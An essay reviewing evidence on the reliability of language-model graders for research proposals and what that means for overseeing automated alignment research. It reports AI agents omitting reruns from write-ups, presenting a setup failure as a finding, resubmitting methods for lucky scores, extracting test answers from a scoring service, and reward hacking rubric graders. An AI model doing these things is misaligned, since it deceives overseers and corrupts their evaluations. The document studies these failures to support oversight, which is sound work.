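Models may also favor their own work. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reviews earlier studies of this preference. Some of it may reflect real differences in quality, but models still favored their own work, and that of related models, after researchers accounted for quality.

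The paper discusses two other explanations. A model may favor familiar text, or it may rate a certain style highly and also write in that style. A panel of models from different companies would partly cancel out each model's preference for its own text, but not a bias toward a style that many of the models both like and write in.

Self-preference does not appear in every task. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, had four models write drafts and used a program to confirm that a draft broke an instruction and that a proposed edit fixed it. The models then accepted or rejected the edit, and showed little or no self-preference. But a grader has much more room for taste when comparing two research proposals than when judging whether an edit satisfies an instruction, which has a clear answer.

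The harm from a grader's general preference for model-written text depends on who wrote the proposals. A Claude model wrote every proposal in TASTE, so this preference would have raised all the grades by similar amounts. In a pool that mixes proposals by people and models, it would push the human proposals down the ranking.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Researchers can measure shared mistakes directly when questions have known answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If errors were independent, a majority vote of 15 models that were each right 70% of the time would be right 95% of the time.

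A standard formula converts this overlap into an effective number of judges. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much information as this many independent judges:

effective judges = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten model judges, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation among nine judges was 0.39, making them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited panel would be equivalent to fewer than three. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

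Better models don't solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues also found stronger dependence among accurate frontier judges, including judges from different companies. Some of this may arise because accurate models err mostly on hard questions, where one wrong answer can look almost right. Mistakes in the answer key may also contribute, since every good model would be marked wrong on the same question.

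Grading a research proposal resembles forecasting, because the grader has to predict whether the plan will work. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o and older Claude and Gemini models on 568 questions. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. These figures probably exaggerate the difference between models and people, because a surprising event makes every forecaster miss in the same direction, and the human range comes from earlier research.

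For research, the evidence of correlated errors is indirect, because measuring them requires knowing the right grades. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* compared reviews of papers in *Nature* and related journals. Pairs of comments by different models made similar criticisms 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs by different people. Similar criticisms can both be correct, since good reviewers should notice the same serious flaw, but some of the resemblance is stock phrasing. Baumann and colleagues found the words "how does the method handle" in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of papers, while no common phrase in the conference's own reviews appeared for even 1%.

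### What a write-up can leave out

Graders can also all make the same mistake because they read the same misleading text. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a method for training language models. Sol's method achieved 15% of the gain of a recent human method, and Fable's achieved none. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. Fable wrote in its notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its write-up entirely.

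Suppose a method does nothing, and its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above the method's true level. A write-up that reports only that run can be word for word the same as an honest report of a real 1.5-point improvement. A grader who sees only the text, whether a person or a model, has no basis for grading the two differently. Training models to earn high grades could make them leave out the other runs more often.

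A careful grader could still lower the grade of any paper that doesn't give the number of runs, or ask for a comparison with the new component removed. Both write-ups also presented methods as new when the models' own reasoning showed that they came from existing work. A grader who knew that work, or could search for it, might notice. False claims of novelty are the most relevant kind of overstatement for proposals, which have no results to inflate.

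Some mistakes are visible in the results. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A grader who saw the failure rate and the limit could suspect the setup. However, Owen and Bye found the reruns only by reviewing records of what the models had done, so a grader of finished research needs the logs and code as well as the paper.

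### Checks that can expose a shared bias

Rewriting a proposal without changing its content tests whether a grader responds to something it should ignore. The grade should stay the same, apart from random variation between runs. An experimenter has to suspect a particular bias before testing for it, as Baig and colleagues did when they hid the motivating questions from the models in TASTE. Rewriting can also have side effects. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the original ICLR papers an average of 5.29 and even the confident rewrites only 4.74. That drop is larger than the gap between the confident and cautious versions, so comparing two rewrites is safer than comparing a rewrite with the original.

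Planting a flaw tests whether the grade falls when it should. The experimenter breaks one part of a sound proposal, for example by removing the comparison group, and so knows the right answer without asking experts. GPT-5.4 caught nearly all the glaring flaws that Ho and colleagues planted. But Dycke and Gurevych (2026), cited in *Style over Substance?*, found that automatic reviewers don't reliably detect faulty reasoning in papers. The difference may be due to how obvious the flaws were, so a good test should include subtle ones. It should also include intact proposals, because a grader that rejects everything would catch every flaw. Even a grader that catches all of 50 planted flaws could miss up to about 6% of similar ones.

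The two tests are most informative together. If cautious wording lowers a proposal's score by 0.4 points and a broken experiment lowers it by 0.3, the grader gives more weight to style than to whether the project can work. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate judges' accuracy and find the errors they share. Pairs of proposals with and without a planted flaw could supply such examples for soundness, but not for importance, because nobody can remove a proposal's importance as cleanly as they can break its method.

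A lab can also check grades of importance against later outcomes, but this takes much more work. If grades correlate with eventual success at 0.3, the lab needs about 85 completed projects for an 80% chance of detecting the relationship. For projects the size of those in the TASTE fellowship, that is about 57 person-years of work. The measure of success also has to be free of the bias being tested. If a grader favors polished prose and readers do too, citations would be a poor way to detect that bias.

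A lab that carries out only the proposals its grader grades highly will never learn whether it rejected good ones. It can find out by carrying out a few proposals chosen at random from the whole pool and comparing their results with their grades.

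## How many models, prompts and runs does a reliable grade need?

In the invented example, six calls per proposal give a generalizability coefficient of 0.46 if one model makes all six, but 0.72 if six models make one each. Such comparisons come from a D study, which uses the variance components from a G study to predict the reliability of designs that nobody has run.

### Six ways to spend six calls

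Averaging divides each error component by the number of different conditions it covers. With *m* models, *p* prompts and *r* runs of each combination:

relative error = IM ÷ *m* + IP ÷ *p* + IMP ÷ *mp* + N ÷ *mpr*

The example's components are 0.30 for the item (I), 0.20 for item by model (IM), 0.03 for item by prompt (IP), 0.08 for the three-way interaction (IMP) and 0.25 for run noise (N). Running one model six times with one prompt shrinks only the noise:

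relative error = 0.20 + 0.03 + 0.08 + 0.25 ÷ 6 = 0.352

generalizability coefficient = 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.352) = 0.46

Six models with one prompt shrink everything except the effect of that prompt:

relative error = 0.20 ÷ 6 + 0.03 + 0.08 ÷ 6 + 0.25 ÷ 6 = 0.118

generalizability coefficient = 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.118) = 0.72

| Six calls per proposal | Relative error | Generalizability coefficient | Dependability coefficient |
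|---|---|---|---|
| 1 model, 1 prompt, 6 runs | 0.352 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| 1 model, 6 prompts | 0.260 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 2 models, 3 prompts | 0.165 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| 3 models, 2 prompts | 0.137 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 6 models, 1 prompt | 0.118 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 6 models, each with its own prompt | 0.093 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

The last design costs no more than the others and is the only one to exceed 0.75. The lab can't tell from this design's grades whether a difference came from the model or its prompt, so it still needs to run a crossed G study first.

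With only one model, reliability can't exceed 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.60, because adding prompts and runs doesn't reduce the item-by-model interaction. Reliability could reach 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.03) = 0.91 with one prompt and unlimited models.

By this formula, a call to a new model is always at least as good as another run of the old one, since either call helps average out the run noise. But the formula treats all models as equally good. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a majority vote of nine models was right on 77.7% of items in one dataset, while the best single model was right on 84.2%. A lab with solid evidence that one model grades better than the rest may be right to use only that model, even if a panel would be more consistent.

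### Where extra calls stop helping

Messing made similar projections for the safety benchmark, where the baseline was one model judging each of 141 answers once with one prompt. Using three models with three prompts would cut the standard error of the benchmark's average score by 49%, at nine times the baseline cost. The full design, with three models, five prompts and eight runs, would cut it by only another 3%, at 120 times the baseline cost.

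Those figures describe an average over 141 answers. The reliability of one answer's grade can be calculated by putting Messing's variance shares for single judgments into the formula. It rises from 0.22 with one call to 0.54 with nine, but only to 0.58 with 120. Most of the remaining error is disagreement among the three models, so a call to a fourth model would help more than another call to the same three.

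Averaging can also bring model grades closer to human grades. On 50 responses about state institutions, Messing found that a single combination of model, prompt and temperature matched the human majority 76% of the time on average. Averaging over models and temperatures raised this to 80%. The best single combination reached 84%, but a researcher would have needed the human verdicts to find it.

### Comparing research systems

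A lab may want to know whether a new automated researcher writes better proposals than the old one. The system is then the object of measurement, and the questions it answers become a facet. With *q* questions, *g* graders and one run each, the error in a system's average score is:

error = SQ ÷ *q* + SG ÷ *g* + (SQG + N) ÷ *qg*

SQ is the system-by-question interaction, SG the system-by-grader interaction and SQG the interaction of all three. Adding questions shrinks every term except SG, which is large if, for example, one grader gives a particular system higher scores because of its writing style.

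Anand measured these components with 42 systems and nine model graders, on questions from several chatbot benchmarks. For MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions, the results imply an error variance of about 0.051 with 30 questions and one grader, of which 0.029 is SG. The smallest detectable difference between two systems, on a scale from 0 to 5, is then:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.051) = 0.63 points

With unlimited questions, the margin of error would still be 1.96 × √(2 × 0.029) = 0.47. Using a second grader on the original 30 questions would reduce it to 0.48, nearly the same improvement.

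Calling a difference of 0.63 "detectable" overstates the test's sensitivity, because a true difference of exactly that size would be significant only half the time. The true difference would have to be about 0.90 to have an 80% chance of being detected.

Anand found that the smallest detectable difference ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points across four sets of questions, each at its usual size. The median of 60 published improvements was 0.28 points, and all 17 improvements on MT-Bench were below the detectable difference for that set. The improvements may still be real, but a single grader's scores are weak evidence for them. These thresholds are stricter than many authors would choose, because they treat disagreement between graders as error. An author who claims only that one named grader prefers the new system can detect smaller differences.

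Across the four sets, the limit on a single grader's reliability was 0.60 to 0.79 with all nine graders and 0.80 to 0.93 with only the six current models. Better instructions also helped. When Anand replaced a general rubric with MT-Bench's own prompt, ten-point scale and reference answers, the number of graders needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. Research proposals have no reference answers, so better instructions would probably help less in grading them.

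These reliabilities also depend on including systems of very different ability. One grader would put neighboring systems in the top ten in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time. A lab comparing successive versions of its own research system may face differences that small.

For MT-Bench, Anand calculated that the best use of 120 calls per system is 30 questions, four graders and one run. With 1,080 calls, it is 108 questions, ten graders and still one run.

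### Scores or pairs?

Anand also had four graders compare each of 12 systems with a fixed baseline system on 24 questions, with each pair shown in both orders. The highest reliability a single grader could reach was 0.99, well above any limit for scores. This estimate is rough because only 11 systems had complete data, but even the low end of its range, 0.93, is as high as the best result for scores.

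Messing's results seem to show the opposite. Using one model instead of three doubled the variance of the average verdict in pairwise comparisons, but raised it by only 23% for scores from 1 to 5. However, the two studies measured different things. In the pairwise comparisons, Messing measured the overall share of A verdicts, which falls when a model tends to choose the text labeled B. That tendency affects all systems in much the same way, so most of its effect cancels when a researcher compares one system with another.

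That cancellation depends on using both orders. In Anand's data, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when it came first, and for one system the gap was 25 points. In Messing's pilot, models chose the second text about 81% of the time. Since the preference can favor either position, a lab can't correct for it without measuring it. Randomizing the order removes the preference from the average over many pairs, but leaves it as noise in each pair. Running both orders is better for ranking individual proposals, and the extra call also averages out some of the noise between runs.

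Comparing proposals with a fixed set of references instead of with each other reduces the number of queries. For 20 proposals and five references, the number falls from 380 to 200 when each pair is judged in both orders. The references should span the range of quality, because if a proposal beats all five, the results don't show whether it is slightly or much better than the best of them.

Scores remain a reasonable choice when graders use the whole scale. In Messing's simulations, scores from well-calibrated graders on a scale of at least seven points recovered rankings about as well as pairwise comparisons did, at a third of the cost. Pairwise comparisons did better when graders bunched their scores in the middle or, like many graders of research, had only three to five grades to choose from.

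### How large should the pilot be?

A lab needs variance components before it can do any of these calculations. Messing recommends at least 30 items and gives three sizes of pilot:

| Pilot with 30 items | Calls | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 2 prompts, 3 runs | 180 | Shows which component is largest |
| 3 prompts, 5 runs | 450 | Gives usable estimates |
| 3 prompts, 5 runs, 3 temperatures, 3 models | 4,050 | Also measures disagreement between models |

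The two cheaper pilots use only one model, so they can't detect the item-by-model interaction, which is often the largest source of error. A lab that grades research would do better to use several models and not vary the temperature. Grading thirty proposals with four models and two prompts, running each prompt twice, takes 480 calls.

Four models give only a rough estimate of how much harshness varies between models, but their disagreement about particular proposals is easier to measure because all 30 proposals provide data on it. The variance between proposals is harder to estimate. With 30 proposals, its standard error would be about 26% of the variance even if there were no grading error. The pilot can therefore show that a second model helps more than a second run, but can't establish whether reliability is 0.65 or 0.75.

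Messing checked the largest pilot against a full study of conservatism ratings, which used 54,000 calls per format. The pilot correctly ranked the main sources of variance in both formats. Its projected variance was within 6% of the full study's for pairs but 26% too low for scores. The pilot's data were a subset of the full study's, so a separate pilot could be further off.

### Why related models add less

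The D study formula assumes that each added model is drawn independently from all the models a lab might have used. Models from one company often grade similarly, so adding more of them doesn't average out their shared differences from other models.

Suppose that half of the example's item-by-model variance (0.10 of 0.20) comes from tendencies that all of a company's models share. Six models from six companies still have a coefficient of 0.72. If the six come from two companies, the interaction contributes 0.10 ÷ 2 + 0.10 ÷ 6 = 0.067 to the error instead of 0.033, and the coefficient drops to 0.66. If they all come from one company, it drops to 0.60, which is the most a single model could reach in the original calculation.

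The lab might not notice this, because a G study that used only that company's models would count their shared taste as variance between proposals and predict a coefficient of 0.80 for the same six models.

Anand found that open-weight models from different families disagreed about twice as much as models from the same family. Using the same model through another provider added almost no independence, since the two versions disagreed at most 5% as much as distinct models did. Hossain and colleagues compared two graders that differed only in the random seed used in training. The two graders' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

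Variety helps only if the added models grade well. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) tested whether conclusions about pairs of AI systems held up when a model from another provider repeated the comparison. Repeating the comparison added nothing when the graders agreed well with human votes. Requiring agreement with a grader that matched human votes poorly cut the share of comparisons that reached a conclusion from 100% to 35%. The study covered only 33 pairs of systems and three low-cost graders, but it is a good reason to test each grader against human judgments before adding it to a panel.

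Even with good graders, reliability can rise faster than agreement with experts. On a set of news summaries, Anand increased the number of graders from one to nine and the number of items from 10 to 50. Reliability rose from 0.71 to 0.96, while the rank correlation with experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

### Can a model replace a human rater?

To compare models with people, a lab needs a set of proposals that both have graded, called an overlap sample. At least three experts should grade each proposal, so that the lab can also measure how well the experts agree. At TASTE's pace of ten minutes per proposal, three experts would need a total of 50 hours to grade 100 proposals. If the model's scores correlate with the experts' at 0.40 in a sample of that size, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.22 to 0.55. With that much uncertainty, a lab can detect a useless grader but can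 seldom tell which of two decent graders is better. The sample should be random, because a sample of difficult proposals would make the model look worse than it is on the whole pool.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) gives a way to decide from such a sample whether a model can replace human raters. The test leaves out each human rater in turn and checks whether the model's scores or that rater's are closer to the other raters' scores. Suppose three experts give a proposal 5, 4 and 3, and the model gives it a 4. With the first expert left out, the model's 4 is closer than that expert's 5 to the remaining scores of 4 and 3.

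The test repeats this over 50 to 100 items and finds how often the model and the human rater are each at least as close as the other. Because models are cheaper, the test subtracts an allowance from the human's rate, which is 0.2 when the raters are experts. The model beats a rater if its rate is significantly higher than the rater's reduced rate, and it passes if it beats at least half of the raters. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with at least one prompt.

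For research scores, this test is too easy to pass. Suppose three experts' scores are roughly normal and have a reliability of 0.30. A program that gave every proposal the average score, without reading any of them, would match two of the experts more closely than the third expert does on about 58% of proposals, and so would pass. The test's results for ratings of summaries show a similar problem. The model with the best average rate against the raters, 0.62, had a correlation of only 0.12 with their scores, while a model with a correlation of 0.54 had a rate of 0.48. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to unbalanced scores and offer a correction.

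A newer test, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), avoids much of the problem. It draws three human grades for each item, replaces one at random with the model's grade, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. It repeats this on many resampled sets of items. The model passes if we can be confident that its grades raise disagreement, measured as one minus alpha, by less than 10%. If alpha among the experts is 0.30, a passing model can lower it by at most 0.07. The program that always gives the average would lower alpha to about 0.15 and fail.

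This version also works when different people grade different items, as in peer review. About 100 items are often enough. Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. Models passed in 35% of the combinations they tested, or 47% when each model used its best prompt. The 47% figure is optimistic because Omar and colleagues chose the prompts after seeing the results.

They advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because a grader that answers at random can pass when agreement is below about 0.1. That rules out using it for proposals like those in TASTE, where researchers' agreement before discussion implied a reliability of about 0.09. Agreement on most peer review scores is at or above the cutoff. A pass would support replacing one of three reviewers with a model, but not replacing all three with the same model, because its particular tastes would decide every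 grade.

### What to report

Anand had a model audit 227 papers that compared AI systems using model graders. About 91% named the grader and 70% gave the number of items, but only 46% reported any uncertainty, 20% said whether they had repeated the evaluation, and 16% controlled the order of presentation. A human check of 30 papers gave a similar figure for repetition.

Messing's checklist starts with the details another researcher would need to repeat the grading: the exact prompts, each model's version and provider, the date, the temperature, the number of runs and the method of extracting scores. The next items are the number of prompt wordings the study tried and who or what wrote them. The fullest reports also include the variance components and the projected precision of the final design.

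For research grades, a reader also needs the rubric, the source of the proposals and any filter they had already passed. The report should explain what happened to refusals, and confirm that repeated runs produced new answers instead of stored copies. Any reliability coefficient should come with the conditions it generalizes over. A lab using the example's six-model design could write:

Six models from six companies each graded 100 unfiltered proposals once, using the same prompt. For new models, prompts and runs, the estimated reliability is 0.72 for ranking proposals and 0.65 for judging them against a fixed cutoff.

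Alongside those figures, the lab should report how well the human experts agreed with each other, how many experts there were, how many proposals they graded and whether they discussed the proposals before grading. If the lab tried several models or prompts and kept the one that agreed best with the experts, it should report the results for all of them and test the chosen one on proposals that weren't used to select it.

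## What does this mean for overseeing automated alignment research?

The evidence supports using model graders to discard clearly flawed alignment proposals, but not relying on them alone to approve finished safety research. Training AI agents on a grader's scores is usually riskier than using the scores to pick one proposal, because training makes the agents produce more of whatever the grader wrongly rewards. The most successful automated alignment research so far avoided much of the problem of unreliable grading by working on tasks with measurable results.

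### Selecting, rewarding and approving research

Some AI safety researchers propose that AI agents should take over more and more alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues sketch a process in which the current generation of agents works with people on methods for aligning the next. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agents are not scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. If the probability is high enough, developers deploy the new agents, which then help assess their successors. Over time, the human researchers come to resemble a funding body, which reads results and decides what to support next.

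Agents can produce far more research than people can read, so a lab would be tempted to use model graders at several points. A grader can be reliable enough for one use and far too unreliable for another. When a grader selects proposals, a mistake may lose a good idea or waste a few days of computing, but the lab can try again with the next batch. If the lab trains its agents on the grades, a persistent error affects everything they write afterwards. If a grader wrongly approves a safety assessment, the lab could deploy a misaligned system, which it may be unable to undo.

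### The winner looks better than it is

Suppose agents write 20 proposals and the lab funds the one with the highest grade. In the invented example, grades from a single call have a variance of 0.86 across proposals, of which 0.30 comes from stable differences between them. (This leaves out harshness.) If all the components are normally distributed, the highest of 20 grades is on average 1.867 standard deviations above the mean:

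apparent lead over the average proposal = 1.867 × √0.86 = 1.73 points

true lead = 1.73 × 0.30 ÷ 0.86 = 0.60 points

The other 1.13 points come from luck and the grader's particular tastes. A panel of three models with two prompts each has less of both:

| Best of 20 proposals | One call | Three models, two prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent lead | 1.73 | 1.23 |
| True lead in universe score | 0.60 | 0.85 |
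| Lead in real quality, if all graders also reward polish | 0.36 | 0.51 |

The last row uses the shared bias from the earlier example, in which 0.12 of the 0.30 came from a liking for polished prose.

Even one noisy call helps with selection, because a proposal picked at random would have no lead on average. But the lab shouldn't trust the winner's score. If a different model with a different prompt regraded the winner, its lead would average 0.60. Rerunning the original model and prompt is a poor check, because the lead would still average 1.23.

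Choosing from 200 proposals instead of 20 would raise the true lead from 0.60 to 0.89, and the apparent lead to 2.55. That improvement depends on the normality assumption. Suppose one proposal in 100 contains a phrase that always earns the top grade, and such proposals are of average quality. A batch of 20 includes at least one 18% of the time, which lowers the winner's expected true lead from 0.60 to 0.49. A batch of 200 includes at least one 87% of the time, which lowers the expected true lead from 0.89 to 0.12, so choosing from the larger batch gives a worse result on average.

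A lab can also inflate a score by choosing among ways of measuring it. When Messing simulated a developer who tries ten configurations and reports the best result, the reported score was on average 0.26 points too high on a scale from 1 to 5. Averaging over three models cut the inflation by 30%, and adding five prompts cut it by 46%. Using eight prompts with a single model cut it by only 12%, because most of the exploitable variance came from differences in how harshly the models graded. Meta made this kind of selection in practice when it privately tested 27 versions of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, and published only the highest-scoring one. A lab that fixes its grader in advance and reports every attempt removes most of the opportunity to inflate scores this way.

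### Why training on the grades is worse

Training agents on grades changes what they write, unlike using the grades only to select a proposal. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a grade as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, so training can raise grades by increasing bias while true quality stalls or falls. Suppose 1% of an agent's proposals contain a phrase that raises their grades, and each round of training doubles the odds that a proposal contains it. After ten rounds, 91% of proposals would contain the phrase.

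Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report such a divergence in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini to check its answers against rubrics. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded its answers to a separate set of questions. Both graders' scores rose at first, but Sonnet's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. If Sonnet were simply a harsher grader, its scores would be lower throughout, but they wouldn't fall while GPT-4o-mini's rose.

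Leaving out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step made the reward harder to exploit, but the science score still fell by 16 to 18 points.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how often the grader used in training gives credit wrongly. They took the criteria that the grader had just begun to mark as satisfied and calculated the share that three stronger models all rejected. With GPT-4o-mini grading medical answers, that share rose from 39% to 65% during training. Yet GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the stronger models on 83% of criteria for the untrained model's answers. A lab that tests its grader only before training may therefore get little warning of such errors.

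A stronger training grader kept the share of wrong credits between 15% and 21%, but it couldn't correct flaws in the rubric. Graders that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while graders without it preferred the untrained model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise.

Those experiments used questions about medicine and science. Goel and colleagues trained a model on research plans and got a better result. Machine learning experts preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons, and the plans' average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. This fits with the other studies, where quality also improved before it declined. A lab can benefit from training on a grader's scores if it also measures quality in some other way and stops training before quality declines.

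*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares training a model with selecting among its outputs and revising its prompts, and finds that no ranking of their risks always holds. The risk depends partly on which of the grader's mistakes each method can find. Training isn't always riskier, because a search through millions of proposals might find a rare way to fool the grader that a short training run never encounters.

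### Will reviewers miss the errors?

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. Their argument is mainly about human reviewers, so replacing model graders with people would not address it. Some steps of the argument have better evidence than others.

The argument begins with tasks that people systematically misjudge. Developers can't safely release a powerful system to see whether it does harm, so they rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much the results reveal. Later experiments correct bad judgments in most sciences, but an overly optimistic assessment in alignment could lead to deployment before anyone notices the mistake. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the UK AI Security Institute's alignment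 team, also identifies the lack of safe feedback from outcomes as a possible obstacle.

This argument is strong for the final safety assessment but weaker for everyday research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith (2025) considers much empirical alignment work similar to normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Studies of expert agreement, including TASTE, can't settle the question, because experts can agree and still share a flaw.

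One reader who replied to Bowkis and colleagues online thinks part of the assessment is easier to supervise than they suggest. Engineers who verify physical systems can measure which situations their tests have covered, so they don't need one overall judgment. But the reader accepts that coverage doesn't show whether a test is relevant to alignment.

Training agents to satisfy reviewers removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Suppose 15 of every 100 papers have a serious flaw, obvious in ten of them and hidden in five. If training eliminates nine of the obvious flaws, reviewers will find one bad paper instead of ten, but the true number will have fallen only from 15 to six. The research has improved, but by less than the reviewers think. The result can also be worse. In the rubric experiments, quality eventually declined while grades rose, though the experiments don't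 show how often this would happen in alignment research that people review.

Errors can also combine across papers. Agents built from the same model share training data and habits, so their papers may rest on the same mistaken assumption. Suppose a developer starts with even odds that a new system is scheming, and each of ten papers reports a result that is twice as likely if it isn't. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rely on one theory of how models behave. The theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case the results would have looked reassuring whether or not the system was scheming. The probability is then

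(0.9 ÷ 1024 + 0.1) ÷ (0.9 ÷ 1024 + 0.1 + 1) = 9.2%

Another reader of Bowkis and colleagues objected that people will trust AI-written papers less, so the main harm will be slower progress rather than false confidence. Some discounting would help, but a fixed discount per paper fails when there are many papers. If the developer treats each result as only 1.2 times as likely if the system is safe as if it is unsafe, ten papers bring the estimated probability that it is unsafe to 14%. Forty papers bring it below 0.1%, although the correct figure is still about 9%.

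The claim that future alignment solutions may depend on arguments people can't follow is a forecast. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that understanding and checking current agents' ideas took them far less time than inventing those ideas would have. However, they expect ideas to become harder to verify if developers reward only outcomes, and they suggest training agents to produce research that people can understand.

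### Ten failures with measurable results

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence that automated alignment research can work. In the study, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten failures in small open-weight models, including deception and sycophancy (going along with a user's false belief). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, ran each one for about 30 minutes, and received scores from three to five benchmarks. The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also improved results on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

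Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' winning method was the best of about 150. If all methods were equally good, the highest of 150 scores would be about 2.6 standard deviations of noise above the true level, compared with 1.0 for the highest of four human scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. Results on the unseen benchmarks are better evidence that the methods work, because the agents couldn't use those scores to select methods.

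Each method's success depended on its benchmark results, so nobody had to judge whether the method was important or promising. Model graders only scored free-form answers on some benchmarks and checked each method's code against fixed rules, such as a ban on using benchmark data.

One side experiment came closer to grading research proposals. For two of the failures, the agents could pursue only methods that a model rated novel enough. The winning methods did at least as well on the benchmarks as the usual ones. In a separate automated audit, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Two cases are too few to show whether a model's judgment of novelty is a useful filter.

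On sycophancy, 98% of the agents used the same basic approach, and on power seeking, 95% did. This somewhat supports the concern about correlated research, although human researchers who had read the same papers might also have converged.

Scoring agents on measured outcomes doesn't prevent cheating. Chen and colleagues detected it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a luckier score, which exploits the same selection effect as reporting the best of ten configurations. In the earlier project by Wen and colleagues, agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. Their best method closed 97% of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels, compared with 23% for the best method tuned by people. But some agents cheated by picking lucky random seeds or extracting test answers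 from the scoring service. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods at production scale, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

### Is judging research easier than doing it?

The case for model graders often rests on the idea that judging work is easier than producing it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains that a producer has to search through a vast number of possibilities, while a judge only has to check one. With a perfect checker, a system could even produce correct work by generating candidates until one passed. Without an exact test, choosing candidates by a grader's judgment raises expected quality but doesn't guarantee a correct result.

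This reasoning is convincing for computer-checked proofs but less so for research proposals, because checking a proposal properly means running the experiment, which is often the hard part. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites work showing that the advantage of checking over producing is fragile when the checker is imperfect, and other work in which models were better at producing than at checking. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) concludes that AI systems are better at producing research than at verifying it. It cites a study in which people carried out both AI-generated and human ideas, and the AI-generated ideas lost more of their apparent quality.

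Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' original researchers to review the results. The researchers rejected both. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections, although it mixed the most serious ones with minor complaints. Kirgis and colleagues see this as a sign that models may judge research better than they produce it, but they point out that a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts, since the test contained no good paper. An outside AI reviewer recommended accepting some early drafts, and both agents gave its lenient verdict too much weight.

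Graders can learn to predict research outcomes when there are results to train on. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of published ideas, labeled by which one did better on benchmarks. Combined with a tool for finding related papers, it was right on 77% of newer pairs, compared with 52% before training. On 45 pairs that experts also judged, it got 29 right and the majority vote of five experts got 22 right, a difference small enough to be luck. The 52% before training may reflect some skill, because a model was marked correct only if it picked the better idea in both orders the pair was shown, and guessing independently each time would do that on only 25% of pairs.

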